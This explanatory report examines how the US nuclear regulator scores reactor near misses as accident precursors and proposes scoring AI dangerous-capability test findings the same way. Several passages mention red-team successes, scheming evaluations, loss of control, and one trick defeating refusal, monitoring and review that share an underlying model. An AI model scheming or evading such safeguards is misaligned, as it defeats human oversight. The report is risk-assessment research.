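# Scoring AI Dangerous-Capability Findings as Accident Precursors

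## Reactor precursors, AI tests and the proposal to score them alike

Precursor scoring measures how close a near miss came to becoming an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, has used it since 1979. When a reactor loses its outside power supply, or a backup pump turns out to have been broken for months, NRC analysts calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage (severe overheating of the reactor fuel), treating whether the remaining safeguards worked as a matter of chance. Near misses are far more common than core damage, which is too rare for anyone to learn much by counting cases.

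Catastrophic AI accidents have no track record either, but AI developers and outside testers regularly get worrying test results, such as a model guiding a novice through a risky laboratory procedure. An untried idea is to score those results as the NRC scores reactor events and use the scores to update estimates of catastrophic risk.

### One reactor accident, step by step

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania has all the parts the method needs. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, it began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A disturbance like this, which starts a possible accident, is called an initiating event. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened when pressure rose. These were the correct responses, but the valve then stuck open.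 Control-room instruments showed it as closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam, and they cut back the emergency water that would have replaced it. The core overheated and partly melted.

A barrier is anything that must fail before an initiating event becomes an accident. The valve and the crew were both barriers, and procedures and institutions can be too. An event tree is a diagram that starts from the initiating event and forks at each barrier, with one branch for the barrier holding, one for it failing, and a probability on each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relief valve sticks once in 50 openings and that a crew overlooks a stuck valve once in 20 times. The path through both failures has a probability of 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000. Now suppose that the valve sticks and the crew notices. There is no meltdown, but one of the two barriers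 has failed, and the probability of an accident along that path, given the stuck valve, is one in 20. A precursor score is a conditional probability of this kind. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the larger exercise of combining event trees with failure data for every barrier to estimate a plant's accident probability.

An event much like the invented case happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 9 June 1985. The reactor lost its main feedwater, an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve failed to close at the proper pressure. Operators shut the block valves behind it and restored the emergency supply. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the event with a score of one in 100.

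A precursor is an event or condition that completes part of a known path to an accident without the accident happening. The path has to be reasonably specific. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* that if analysts could pair any event with a ruptured reactor vessel, everything would be a precursor.

### How the scoring began

The method grew out of a dispute over the probability of reactor accidents. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the agency's historian Tom Wellock, traces it to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted nuclear power and wanted to convince the public that such accidents were very unlikely. The AEC had no meltdowns from which to calculate a rate, so Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the AEC borrowed fault trees, diagrams that NASA and aircraft makers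 used to trace how component failures combine. They spent three years and $3 million applying them to reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* records that Stephen Hanauer of the AEC asked beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, drew fierce criticism when it came out in 1975. The NRC, which had by then taken over the AEC's regulatory work, appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but poorly carried out. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they found the error bounds "greatly understated". They also held that no event tree can be complete in a mathematical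 sense, so any result from one is open to doubt. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the limit set by experience.

The committee still wanted more analysis of this kind, with more real data. It asked the NRC to analyse significant accident sequences and precursors as they occurred in operating plants, using the methods of WASH-1400, with peer review.

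In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of WASH-1400's executive summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It involved a small coolant leak and operator error, both of which WASH-1400 had identified as important contributors to meltdown risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory staff were giving those findings too little weight.

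Work on precursors started that June at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened some 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, read 529 of them closely, classed 169 as precursors and picked out 52 as significant. They ranked the events by score and used the scores to estimate that American reactors suffered severe core damage 1.7 to 4.5 times per thousand reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). This estimate was high enough to make the report controversial, and Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of it.

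The programme could start quickly because the data already existed. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that the law required plants to report every failure of a safety function, and that the NRC inspectors stationed at each plant would easily notice if a report was missing.

### What AI testers look for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to severe harm. It may be as simple as a set of exam questions on virology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one of the more demanding kinds, threat simulations in which novices attempt a mock version of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in success rates between the two groups is the uplift, which is how much using the AI system increases a person's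 chance of completing a harmful task.

Developers connect such results to written policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR finds that these policies define capability thresholds at which a model would pose severe risk, and the steps a developer must take when a model reaches one: guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more closely, restrict how people can use it, or stop deployment or development until safeguards are adequate.

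Red-team tests are deliberately staged attacks. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, note that some red teams examine a company's security from an attacker's perspective, while others try to draw harmful output from the model itself. A contained red-team success is a test in which the AI system or its tester achieves a harmful step but safeguards prevent real damage. Containment sometimes fails, and in 2026 some tests reached real systems.

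AI testers already use the word "precursor", but in a different sense. In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*, Apollo Research uses it for a milder ability that is expected to appear before a dangerous one. In May 2024 its researchers built tests of a model's reasoning about itself and about other minds, as early warnings of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend). The tests predicted the later scheming results only to a limited degree. A reactor precursor is an event that could lead to an accident, rather than an ability, so scores for the two kinds of precursor would measure different things.

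### The proposed correspondence

| Reactor term | AI counterpart | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault with no initiating event, such as a broken backup pump | A dangerous capability that turns up in a test | The model has not broken down; it does more than people expected |
| Initiating event | An attempt at misuse, or a harmful action that a model starts by itself | In a test, the tester often supplies it deliberately |
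| Interrupted accident | Contained red-team success | Safeguards in the test may differ from those around the product |
| Barriers | Safeguards such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and weight security, plus obstacles in the outside world | Few have a failure rate from long service |
| Core damage | Catastrophe at a stated threshold | Core damage is one physical condition; catastrophes take many forms |
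| Reactor-years of exposure | Test runs or deployed agent-hours | Testers choose how many runs to make and how hard to push |

The top row needs some defence, because a capable model is not much like a faulty pump. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, represents the distance between a person and a serious harm as a ladder. Each person starts with some rungs in place, AI adds others, and the rest stay missing. A model may explain uranium enrichment, for example, but it does not supply centrifuges. On this picture, a novice's ignorance is a barrier to harm, and a model that removes the ignorance weakens that barrier, much as a broken pump weakens a plant's defences. The comparison therefore holds, but this barrier lies outside the developer's control, and its strength depends on who is using the model. The same test result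 would deserve one score for a lone novice and another for a state weapons programme that already had the expertise.

Core damage is also a less severe endpoint than its place in the table suggests. The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor, but the NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects. Reactor scores stop at core damage, when further barriers still protect the public. A faithful AI version might also stop before the public is harmed, for example at the theft of a model's weights. Scoring all the way to mass death would require estimating more branches, with less data for each.

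### How large a catastrophe

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold for catastrophe at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. This report uses that threshold unless it gives another figure. Koessler and Schuett have in mind something on the scale of several million deaths. Some forecasters reserve the word for the death of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people.

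A score is meaningful only once its harm threshold is fixed. A one-in-1,000 chance of 50 deaths is a very different claim from a one-in-1,000 chance of 800 million. The larger harm would normally require more barriers to fail, such as public-health responses that could stop a small outbreak from growing.

### Whether anyone has published such a score

A limited search of research papers and the open web found no published precursor score for an AI test finding. The search did not cover news reports or commentary on the 2026 incidents, which may include such a score.

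It did find some related work, though none of it concerns what a general-purpose model might help someone do. Two papers calculate accident probabilities for machines that do a bounded job. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) finds that a humanoid robot's chance of an accident reaches about 0.8 once three distinct warning signs, such as a leaning torso, occur together. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) covers AI working alongside people in an industrial plant and estimates an accident probability between about eight in a million and one in 9,000, depending on the failure rates assumed. *Modeling Dynamic Risk Perception Using Large Language Model (LLM) Agents* (2025) instead uses a language model to do the scoring. The model reads reports of chemical accidents and raises its estimate of disaster risk by about 8% with each precursor.

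Other work covers the right events but leaves out the probability. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the AI Incident Database rates incidents by severity of harm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* uses a five-level severity scale and allows for near misses. But a near miss has done little or no harm, so rating by harm does not distinguish a trivial one from one that nearly killed thousands.

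*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a blueprint. It describes how a probabilistic model could incorporate benchmark results, red-team exercises and incidents as they arrive, but it presents this as a research agenda and estimates no risk. For loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) takes a pessimistic view of the available inputs, because researchers have no established way to break the path into steps and no catastrophic case has ever occurred. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) leaves to future research the central question of which deviations count as warning shots and how far anyone can extrapolate from them. Missing inputs may therefore explain the gap in the literature better than neglect does.

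### Ranking, trends and absolute probabilities

People could want a precursor score for three different jobs, and a score good enough for one may be useless for another.

Ranking is the least demanding use of the scores. In *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the NRC says its programme aims to "identify, document, and rank" events. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes the score as an estimate of the defence that remains after an event, which makes it suitable for ranking. An AI developer with forty worrying findings and a small safety team could use such a list. If the event tree made every score ten times too high, the order would not change. But the order could be wrong when findings come from different trees, because the error in the tree for biological weapons may differ from the error in the tree for cyberattacks.

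Tracking a trend requires consistent methods. The NRC tests statistically whether precursors are becoming more or less frequent from year to year. But Sattison warned against reading overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because its selection rules and models had changed so often. AI testing changes faster. If testers make twice as many attempts this year, or find better ways to draw out an AI model's abilities, they will record more contained successes even if the models stay the same.

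An absolute probability, such as the chance of a catastrophe in the next twelve months, requires all of that plus a tree that omits no important path, sound numbers on its branches, and a known amount of exposure. Reactor analysts had trouble estimating one even with eleven years of event reports. According to the preface to Minarick and Kukielka's study, its core-damage rate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. Lewis and colleagues had advised the NRC generally to avoid absolute probabilities unless it had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty. Where the data were thin, they still thought it worth drawing the trees to find out how an accident could unfold, and they wanted analysts to state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" what they could not.

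## How the nuclear regulator scores a single event

The NRC keeps a risk model for each reactor. To score an event, an analyst changes that reactor's model to match what happened and calculates how likely core damage was under those conditions. The calculation is short, and most of the judgement goes into choosing which events to score and what to change in the model.

### From event report to precursor

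The process starts with the event reports that plants must file by law. The penalties for leaving one out are so severe that Sattison called compliance "virtually absolute". Staff at Idaho National Laboratory, which works for the NRC, check each report against a list of criteria. They pass it on if the reactor shut down unexpectedly and something else also went wrong, if the plant lost outside power or reactor coolant, or if part of a safety system could not have worked. They can also pass on any other report of an event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. About 85% of reports go no further. The NRC excludes security reports from the programme, so its scores cover breakdowns, mistakes and bad weather but not deliberate attacks, which are a large part of what AI testers worry about.

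*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counted 165 event reports in 2024. Screeners ruled out 141 of them, and analysts judged nine of the other 24 to be precursors. A tenth precursor, which had no event report, came from an inspection finding after a backup diesel generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed during a 24-hour test. Six of the ten precursors involved a backup diesel generator or the equipment that serves it. One faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted as two precursors, one for each reactor.

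An analyst who receives a report first looks for a quick reason to drop it. At the Dresden plant in Illinois, for instance, workers found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system. A later evaluation showed that the system would have worked anyway, so the event was not a precursor.

Analysts can also use the colour ratings that NRC inspectors give to lapses by plant staff. Green means the lapse added a core-damage probability below one in a million, White means up to one in 100,000, Yellow means up to one in 10,000, and Red means anything higher. If one lapse accounts for the whole event, its colour usually becomes the official score. Of the ten precursors in 2024, only two have a numerical score. Seven are scored only as White, so readers can't rank those seven against one another from the published scores.

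However, an event can be a precursor even if no one was at fault. When the NRC decided that no staff lapse had caused a diesel failure at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, analysts ran their own calculation. Hunter reports that they found the failure was a precursor for both of the plant's reactors.

A full analysis uses the plant's own model, but the programme began with only two sets of event trees, one for each main type of American reactor. Each set covered four initiating events. Sattison dates the first models built specially for the programme to the analysis of 1994 events, when 75 models covered more than 100 reactors. For 1990, after a decade of work, the programme published 28 precursors and listed another 53 potentially significant events that analysts found impractical to score or knew too little about. By 1997 that second list was empty. A new programme for AI would probably start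 with a long list of unscored events, and publishing it would at least show how much the scores left out.

The analyst first calculates the risk as if the crew did nothing to recover, then gives credit for repairs and workarounds that the crew could have managed. A second analyst and a manager check the result. The NRC then sends the draft analysis to the plant, which has 30 days to comment. Until 2024, the NRC sent only drafts with scores of at least one in 10,000, but it now sends one for every precursor.

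A plant may reply that its crew had another way to pump water into the steam generators. The NRC counts the extra pump only if it was in place at the time, written procedures covered its use, operators had trained on it, and they would have had time to start it. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not lower the score of a bad test result by pointing to a safeguard it added afterwards.

### Two kinds of score and three thresholds

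If an initiating event occurred, such as a reactor trip (an automatic shutdown), the analyst calculates a conditional core damage probability, or CCDP. This is the probability of core damage given that event and the plant's condition at the time, including any broken equipment.

If equipment was faulty but no initiating event occurred, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability, or ΔCDP. This is the probability of core damage that the fault added over the time it was present. For one kind of initiating event, the formula is:

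ΔCDP = initiating events per year × years the fault lasted × (CCDP with the fault − CCDP without it)

A real analysis adds up this quantity across all kinds of initiating events in the model. If a reactor trips while equipment is faulty, the analyst calculates both scores and keeps the higher one.

An event is a precursor if its score is at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million). The NRC calls a precursor important at 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) and significant at 10⁻³ (one in 1,000). The lowest threshold first applied to the events of 1987, when it excluded 30 of 63 candidates. Earlier reports had included events with scores below one in a billion.

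The NRC includes significant precursors in its annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out on 16 June 2026. According to a Federal Register notice (2026) published the same day, no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence in fiscal year 2025, which implies that none scored as high as one in 1,000.

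The NRC has a special rule for initiating events so that it does not have to analyse every uncomplicated reactor trip. For each plant, it calculates the CCDP for a lasting loss of the main feedwater supply and for a lasting loss of the condenser that normally carries heat away. If the higher of the two CCDPs is above 10⁻⁶, it becomes that plant's threshold for initiating events.

Because the threshold varies by plant, an event can count as a precursor even when a higher-scoring event elsewhere does not. In March 2024 a transformer at Waterford failed and caught fire, the reactor tripped, and one of the plant's safety circuits had to run on its diesel generator. Analysts calculated a CCDP of 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the event was not a precursor. Four months later a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant scored 4 × 10⁻⁶ and did count. The number of precursors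 in a year is therefore not quite the number of events above a fixed level of risk.

### A worked example with two diesels

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and most of the pumps that remove this heat need electricity. A hypothetical plant has two backup diesel generators, either of which can supply enough power. Each has a 0.03 probability of failing when needed. If both fail, there is a 0.1 probability that outside power returns too late to save the core. These numbers are invented, but 0.03 is close to the 0.027 that NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook its analysts follow, gives for a diesel generator failing to keep running through a 24-hour emergency.

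Suppose first that outside power is lost while both diesels are available and that their failures are independent. Core damage requires both to fail and power to return late:

CCDP = 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 9 × 10⁻⁵

Now suppose that one diesel had already failed when the power went. Its failure is a fact, so its probability becomes 1:

CCDP = 1 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻³

The broken diesel makes the event about 33 times more dangerous, enough to count as a significant precursor. A similar real event occurred at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in 1996. A storm cut the power, and one diesel started but could not supply its circuit for almost two and a half hours. The NRC scored the event at 2 × 10⁻³.

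Suppose instead that the diesel is out for 30 days and the outside power never fails. If this plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years, the score is:

ΔCDP = 0.03 × 30/365 × (3 × 10⁻³ − 9 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶

That makes the fault a precursor, but a minor one. The same broken diesel scores about 400 times higher if a storm cuts the power during those 30 days. Luck therefore strongly affects the score, even though the NRC tries to exclude it from the calculation further along the path.

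Anyone scoring AI tests would have to choose between these two formulas, and that choice could affect the score more than any other input. A dangerous capability found in a test resembles the broken diesel on a calm day. Scoring it requires an estimate of how often people attempt that kind of misuse and how long the model stays available to them. Scoring a successful staged attack with the CCDP formula, as if the attacker were real, would leave out the factor that makes the calm-day score so much lower, which for the diesel was 0.03 × 30/365. Reactor analysts can take that factor from long records of power cuts, but AI developers have no comparable record of attempts at mass harm.

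### How long a fault lasted, and what else was broken

The diesel's 30-day outage may be partly an estimate. Diesels stand idle most of the time, and plants discover many faults only at the next test. Suppose a diesel passes a test, fails the next one 28 days later and takes two days to repair. If the damage occurred as operators shut it down after the first test, the diesel was unavailable for all 30 days. If corrosion disabled it at some unknown point between the tests, NRC analysts count half the interval plus the repair time, or 16 days, and the score falls from about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶.

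Analysts use a different rule for wear that builds up only while a machine is running. The handbook describes a component that runs for four hours in each monthly test and breaks down at the end of September. An emergency could require it to run for 24 hours, as long as six monthly tests combined. The analysts therefore treat the component as having been unable to do its job for six months, even though it passed several tests in that time, because short tests can miss a failure that would appear in a longer run.

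Analysts usually count no more than one year of a fault's duration, even for a design fault as old as the plant. This limits the score for a single broken diesel in the example to about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low for an important precursor even if the diesel had never worked.

Faults that overlap can matter much more than their separate scores suggest. Suppose that the second diesel was undergoing maintenance for five of the 30 days. During those five days neither diesel could run, so the only remaining barrier was the return of outside power, and the CCDP after a power cut would have been 0.1. The analyst scores the two periods separately and adds them:

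- 25 days with one diesel out: 0.03 × 25/365 × (3 × 10⁻³ − 9 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.6 × 10⁻⁵
- 5 days with both out: 0.03 × 5/365 × (0.1 − 9 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁵

The total is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly seven times the score for the broken diesel alone, and almost all of it comes from the five days.

The standard plant model already allows for some maintenance, giving a diesel generator a 1.5% chance of being out for maintenance or testing at any moment, or about 32 hours in three months. If one diesel was broken for three months and the other was in maintenance for only 15 hours of that time, the model already covers the overlap, and counting it again would inflate the score. If the second diesel was out for seven days of a 15-day fault in the first, the analyst models the overlap explicitly.

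Analysts search the plant's other reports for overlapping faults, normally going back no more than a year. They can miss some because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one train (one of several duplicate sets of equipment) in a larger system, and because the NRC does not redo a finished analysis when a later report reveals an overlap. Instead, it considers the overlap when it analyzes the later report, provided that report passes the initial screening.

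### Why equipment that worked can still fail in the model

All the NRC's scores depend on what it calls the "failure memory approach". Analysts assign an observed failure a probability of 1 and leave the failure probabilities of barriers that worked unchanged. In the example, the failure probability was therefore 1 for the diesel that failed and still 0.03 for the one that worked.

Analysts treat the failures observed in an event as certain, but they give each barrier that held some chance of failing. Every precursor ended without core damage, so if analysts treated the barriers that held as certain to hold, every score would be zero. If they treated observed failures as matters of chance, a broken diesel would not change the score, and analysts would learn nothing from the event. When South Texas lost power in 2024, the emergency diesels and feedwater pumps started, but the event still scored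 4 × 10⁻⁶ because they might not have.

Analysts need engineering knowledge to decide what counts as a failure. A diesel generator that should take over the plant's electrical load within 10 seconds but needs 20 violates the terms of the licence. Analysts do not count it as failed in the risk model, however, if 20 seconds is still soon enough to prevent the accidents in question. When equipment works but less reliably than it should, they raise its failure probability instead of setting it to 1, or require more of the remaining equipment to work.

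The handbook also covers failures that occur only in tests. Analysts treat such a failure as certain if the test closely mimics a real emergency. If engineers can neither repeat the failure nor find its cause, analysts still count it, but they assume the crew could have recovered from it and that it lasted for about one interval between tests.

Many AI findings would be hard to treat as certain. A seized pump fails every time the crew tries to start it, but a language model may complete a dangerous task in three runs out of 100, and an attacker may be able to try many times. Raising the probability, as analysts do for unreliable equipment, fits such a result better than setting it to 1. Someone would still have to work out the new probability, accounting for how many attempts an attacker could make before anyone noticed.

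### Failures with a shared cause

The diesels in the example have so far failed independently. Real ones may share a manufacturer, a set of maintenance instructions and a mechanic who misreads them. Suppose that, because of such links, the failure of one diesel raises the other's failure probability from 0.03 to 0.08. The score for a power loss with one diesel already failed becomes:

CCDP = 1 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 8 × 10⁻³

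It has more than doubled, although nobody has found anything wrong with the second diesel. The plant's ordinary risk has also risen. With both diesels available, the CCDP is now 0.03 × 0.08 × 0.1, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, instead of 9 × 10⁻⁵. The score for the 30-day fault rises from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The NRC estimates the strength of these links from past failures. Its handbook works through a plant with three diesels, any one of which would be enough. In the data for such groups, about 98.6% of failure events involved one diesel, 1.1% involved two and 0.35% all three. Combined with the failure probability of 0.027, these shares give three quantities:

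- a particular diesel fails alone: 0.0264
- a particular pair fails from one cause: 0.000147
- all three fail from one cause: 0.000093

A shared cause can contribute to the loss of all three diesels in two ways. It can disable two while the third fails by itself, which can happen in three combinations, or disable all three at once. The total probability is 3 × 0.0264 × 0.000147 + 0.000093, or about 1.05 × 10⁻⁴.

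Once one diesel has failed, the probability of losing the other two in a way that involves a shared cause rises about 37-fold, to 0.39%. Most of that is the 0.35% chance that whatever stopped the first diesel would also stop the other two.

Even a weak link between any two diesels can have this effect. On the same figures, one failure raises the failure probability of a particular second diesel only from about 0.027 to 0.035, so the 0.08 in the example is an unusually close link. Each added diesel greatly reduces the risk that all of them fail independently, but does not reduce the risk from a cause that disables them all at once. Shared causes therefore account for a larger share of the risk as a plant adds duplicate barriers.

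After one diesel fails, operators often test the other and report that it runs perfectly. The NRC gives no credit for this in the score. A shared fault is unlikely even after one failure, so the second diesel would usually pass whether or not the risk had been real. The rule follows from the failure memory approach, which treats a success after the event as only one of the outcomes that chance could have produced.

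That argument is persuasive when a fault might have spread but happened not to, and weaker when engineers take the second diesel apart and show that it never had the faulty part. The NRC allows exceptions when a cause could not have affected both machines, or when a plant had defences well beyond normal practice, but it expects these exceptions to be extremely rare. It accepts that its adjusted probabilities may be too high or too low, but argues for using them because leaving the probability unchanged after a failure would always understate the risk.

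Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues set out these principles in a report for the NRC. In practice, analysts normally look for shared causes only among duplicate equipment in the same system. For example, they do not model a maintenance error that could disable both a diesel and a cooling pump, because the groups would become too large and there are too few data on such failures. The NRC acknowledges that this leaves out some risk. The omission could be more serious for AI. If a developer used the same underlying model to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations and review alerts, one trick might defeat all three safeguards. An analyst who multiplied the safeguards' separate failure rates would then get a score that was far too low.

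## How scored events become an accident probability, and what that assumes

A precursor score describes one event at one plant. Analysts turn a collection of scores into an accident rate by adding them up and dividing by exposure, the amount of activity that produced the events:

accident rate ≈ sum of precursor scores ÷ exposure

Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without an accident but have 20 precursors, each with a score of one in 1,000. The scores add up to 0.02 accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, or an estimated rate of one accident in 50,000 reactor-years.

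Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) give the reasoning in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. The expected number of accidents is the probability that each dangerous condition arises, multiplied by the probability that it then leads to core damage, summed over all conditions. A long record shows which conditions did arise, so analysts can estimate this sum by adding up the scores of the conditions they observed, where each score is the probability that the condition leads to core damage.

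One high score can outweigh all the others combined. In Minarick and Kukielka's study, the Three Mile Island accident scored 1, as much as a thousand precursors scored at one in 1,000 each. Dividing that 1 by the study's 432 reactor-years gives 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years from Three Mile Island alone.

### Counting the same failures twice

Imagine 1,000 initiating events at plants with two independent barriers, A and B, each of which fails one time in ten. An accident requires both to fail, so about ten of the events end in accidents. Under the NRC's failure memory approach, the scores come out like this:

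| What happened | Events | Score for each | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both barriers held | 810 | 0.01 | 8.1 |
| Only A failed | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Only B failed | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Both failed | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| All events | 1,000 | | 36.1 |

The sum implies 36 accidents, but only ten happened. The 810 events in the top row score 0.01 each because A and B might both have failed. If the analyst used these same 1,000 events to estimate how often A fails, then A's failures have already raised the scores in the top row, and they are counted again in the rows where A did fail.

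Taking A's failure rate from another set of plants would not remove the overcount. The scores in the top row would still include the chance that A fails, and the analyst would also score A's actual failures. Each further barrier of the same kind multiplies the overcount by 1.9. To avoid it, the analyst has to score at a single stage, either all 1,000 events at 0.01 or only the 100 failures of A at 0.1, both of which give ten. The NRC's minimum score for a precursor also reduces the overcount, because it removes many events in which every barrier held.

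Minarick and Kukielka's study had this problem in both forms. It took many of its failure probabilities from the same precursors that it then scored. According to NRC's *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983), the team weighted each failure by how hard it would have been to fix quickly, added up the weights, and divided by the estimated number of times the equipment had to work. For the backup feedwater supply, eight failures with a combined weight of 6.1 produced a failure probability of 1.1 in 1,000. One of the eight was the failure at Three Mile Island, so that failure raised the scores of other feedwater events, while the accident itself entered the sum of scores as a 1.

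That score of 1 is also open to question. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the relief valve at Three Mile Island could have closed, which would have prevented the meltdown. They argue that scoring the accident as certain makes the sum too high.

Science Applications, whose staff had done much of the study, set up a separate team to look at the complaints. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) considered the objection that the study had added real failures to probabilities of failure. They defended the sum as an indicator of how the industry had performed and thought it suitable for comparing one period with another, but advised against treating it as an accurate accident rate or using it to predict. This seems right, because an overcount of about 3.6 in both decades would cancel out of a comparison between them, provided that the plants had similar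 barriers and analysts applied the same rules.

Later statistical work by Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, confirmed that the sum of conditional probabilities overestimates the rate of severe core damage. The size of the overestimate on real data is harder to establish. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared the sum with three alternative estimators on events from 1990 to 1993. Because nobody knows the true accident rate, the paper could compare the four estimators only with one another.

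The NRC uses lessons from its precursor analyses to improve its plant models, for example by adding shared causes of failure or ways for a crew to recover. The models and the precursor scores are therefore not independent, so a match between a model's accident rate and the summed scores is weaker confirmation of the model than it would be if they were.

### How a near miss can raise or lower the estimate

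Every event analysts score increases the sum, even if the barriers worked as intended. *The analysis of accident precursors and near misses* (Bier and Mosleh, 1990) and *On the inclusion of precursor and near miss events in quantitative risk assessments* (Kaplan, 1990) instead use Bayes' theorem. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and revises it as evidence arrives. Both successes and failures count as evidence, as they do in the method Johnson and Rasmuson developed for the NRC.

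Take a system with one barrier. Initiating events occur at a rate of λ per year, and the barrier fails with probability p when an event tests it. The accident rate is λ × p. The analyst knows neither number exactly and describes each with a standard distribution:

- Beta(1, 9) for p is roughly what someone would believe after seeing one failure and nine successes. Its mean is 1/10, or 0.100.
- Gamma(a, b years) for λ is roughly what someone would believe after seeing a events in b years. Its mean is a/b.

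Updating then requires only addition. A barrier that holds adds one success, so p becomes Beta(1, 10), with a mean of 1/11, or 0.091. One event in one year adds 1 to a and 1 to b.

Two analysts might both put λ at 0.05 a year, though one has almost no experience of such events and uses Gamma(0.5, 10 years), while the other has a long record and uses Gamma(50, 1,000 years). Both start with an estimated accident rate of 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005 a year. One event then occurs within a year, and the barrier holds.

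For the inexperienced analyst, the mean of λ rises from 0.05 to 1.5/11, or 0.136. Multiplying by 0.091 gives an accident rate of 0.0124 a year, about two and a half times the starting figure. For the experienced analyst, the mean of λ rises only from 0.05 to 51/1,001, or 0.051, and the accident rate falls to 0.0046 a year.

| What happens in the year | Accident rate, λ poorly known | Accident rate, λ well known |
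|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| No event | 0.0045 | 0.0050 |
| One event, barrier holds | 0.0124 | 0.0046 |
| One event, barrier fails | 0.0248 | 0.0093 |

The near miss suggests that events may be more common than the analyst thought, but also that the barrier may be more reliable, because it held. The analyst with 50 events on record already knew how common events were, so only the evidence about the barrier matters, and the estimate falls. For the analyst with no real record, the evidence that events are more common outweighs the evidence about the barrier, so the estimate rises. If the experienced analyst had instead added up scores, using 0.1 for each event, the estimate would have risen slightly, from 0.0050 to 0.0051.

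With the same starting means, the two effects cancel when a is about 9.5, close to the ten trials' worth of knowledge about the barrier. As a rule of thumb, a near miss raises the estimate if analysts have seen fewer events than tests of the barrier, and lowers it if they have seen more.

Reactor data include both kinds of event. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* uses Gamma(54.5, 1,750 reactor-years) for the rate of losing outside power, which happens about once in 32 reactor-years. For a total loss of service water, which cools essential equipment, it uses Gamma(0.5, 2,032 reactor-years), or about once in 4,000. One more power loss in the next reactor-year would raise the estimated rate of power loss by less than 2%, whereas one total loss of service water would triple the estimated rate of service water loss. No single success of a well-tested barrier could offset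 that tripling.

Most reactor precursors also involve a failed barrier, so they indicate more risk than the example suggests. Suppose the experienced analyst's system has two independent barriers, each starting at Beta(1, 9). In the next event, one fails and the other holds. The first barrier's estimated failure probability rises to 2/11 and the second's falls to 1/11, so the probability that both fail rises from 0.010 to 0.017. The estimated accident rate rises by about two-thirds, even though events are no more common than the analyst thought.

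In the example, past events change what the analyst knows about λ and p, but they have no effect on when the next event happens. A run of near misses therefore doesn't make an accident "overdue". *Interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, describes the belief that it does as one form of the gambler's fallacy. The opposite form is the belief that near misses will go on being near misses.

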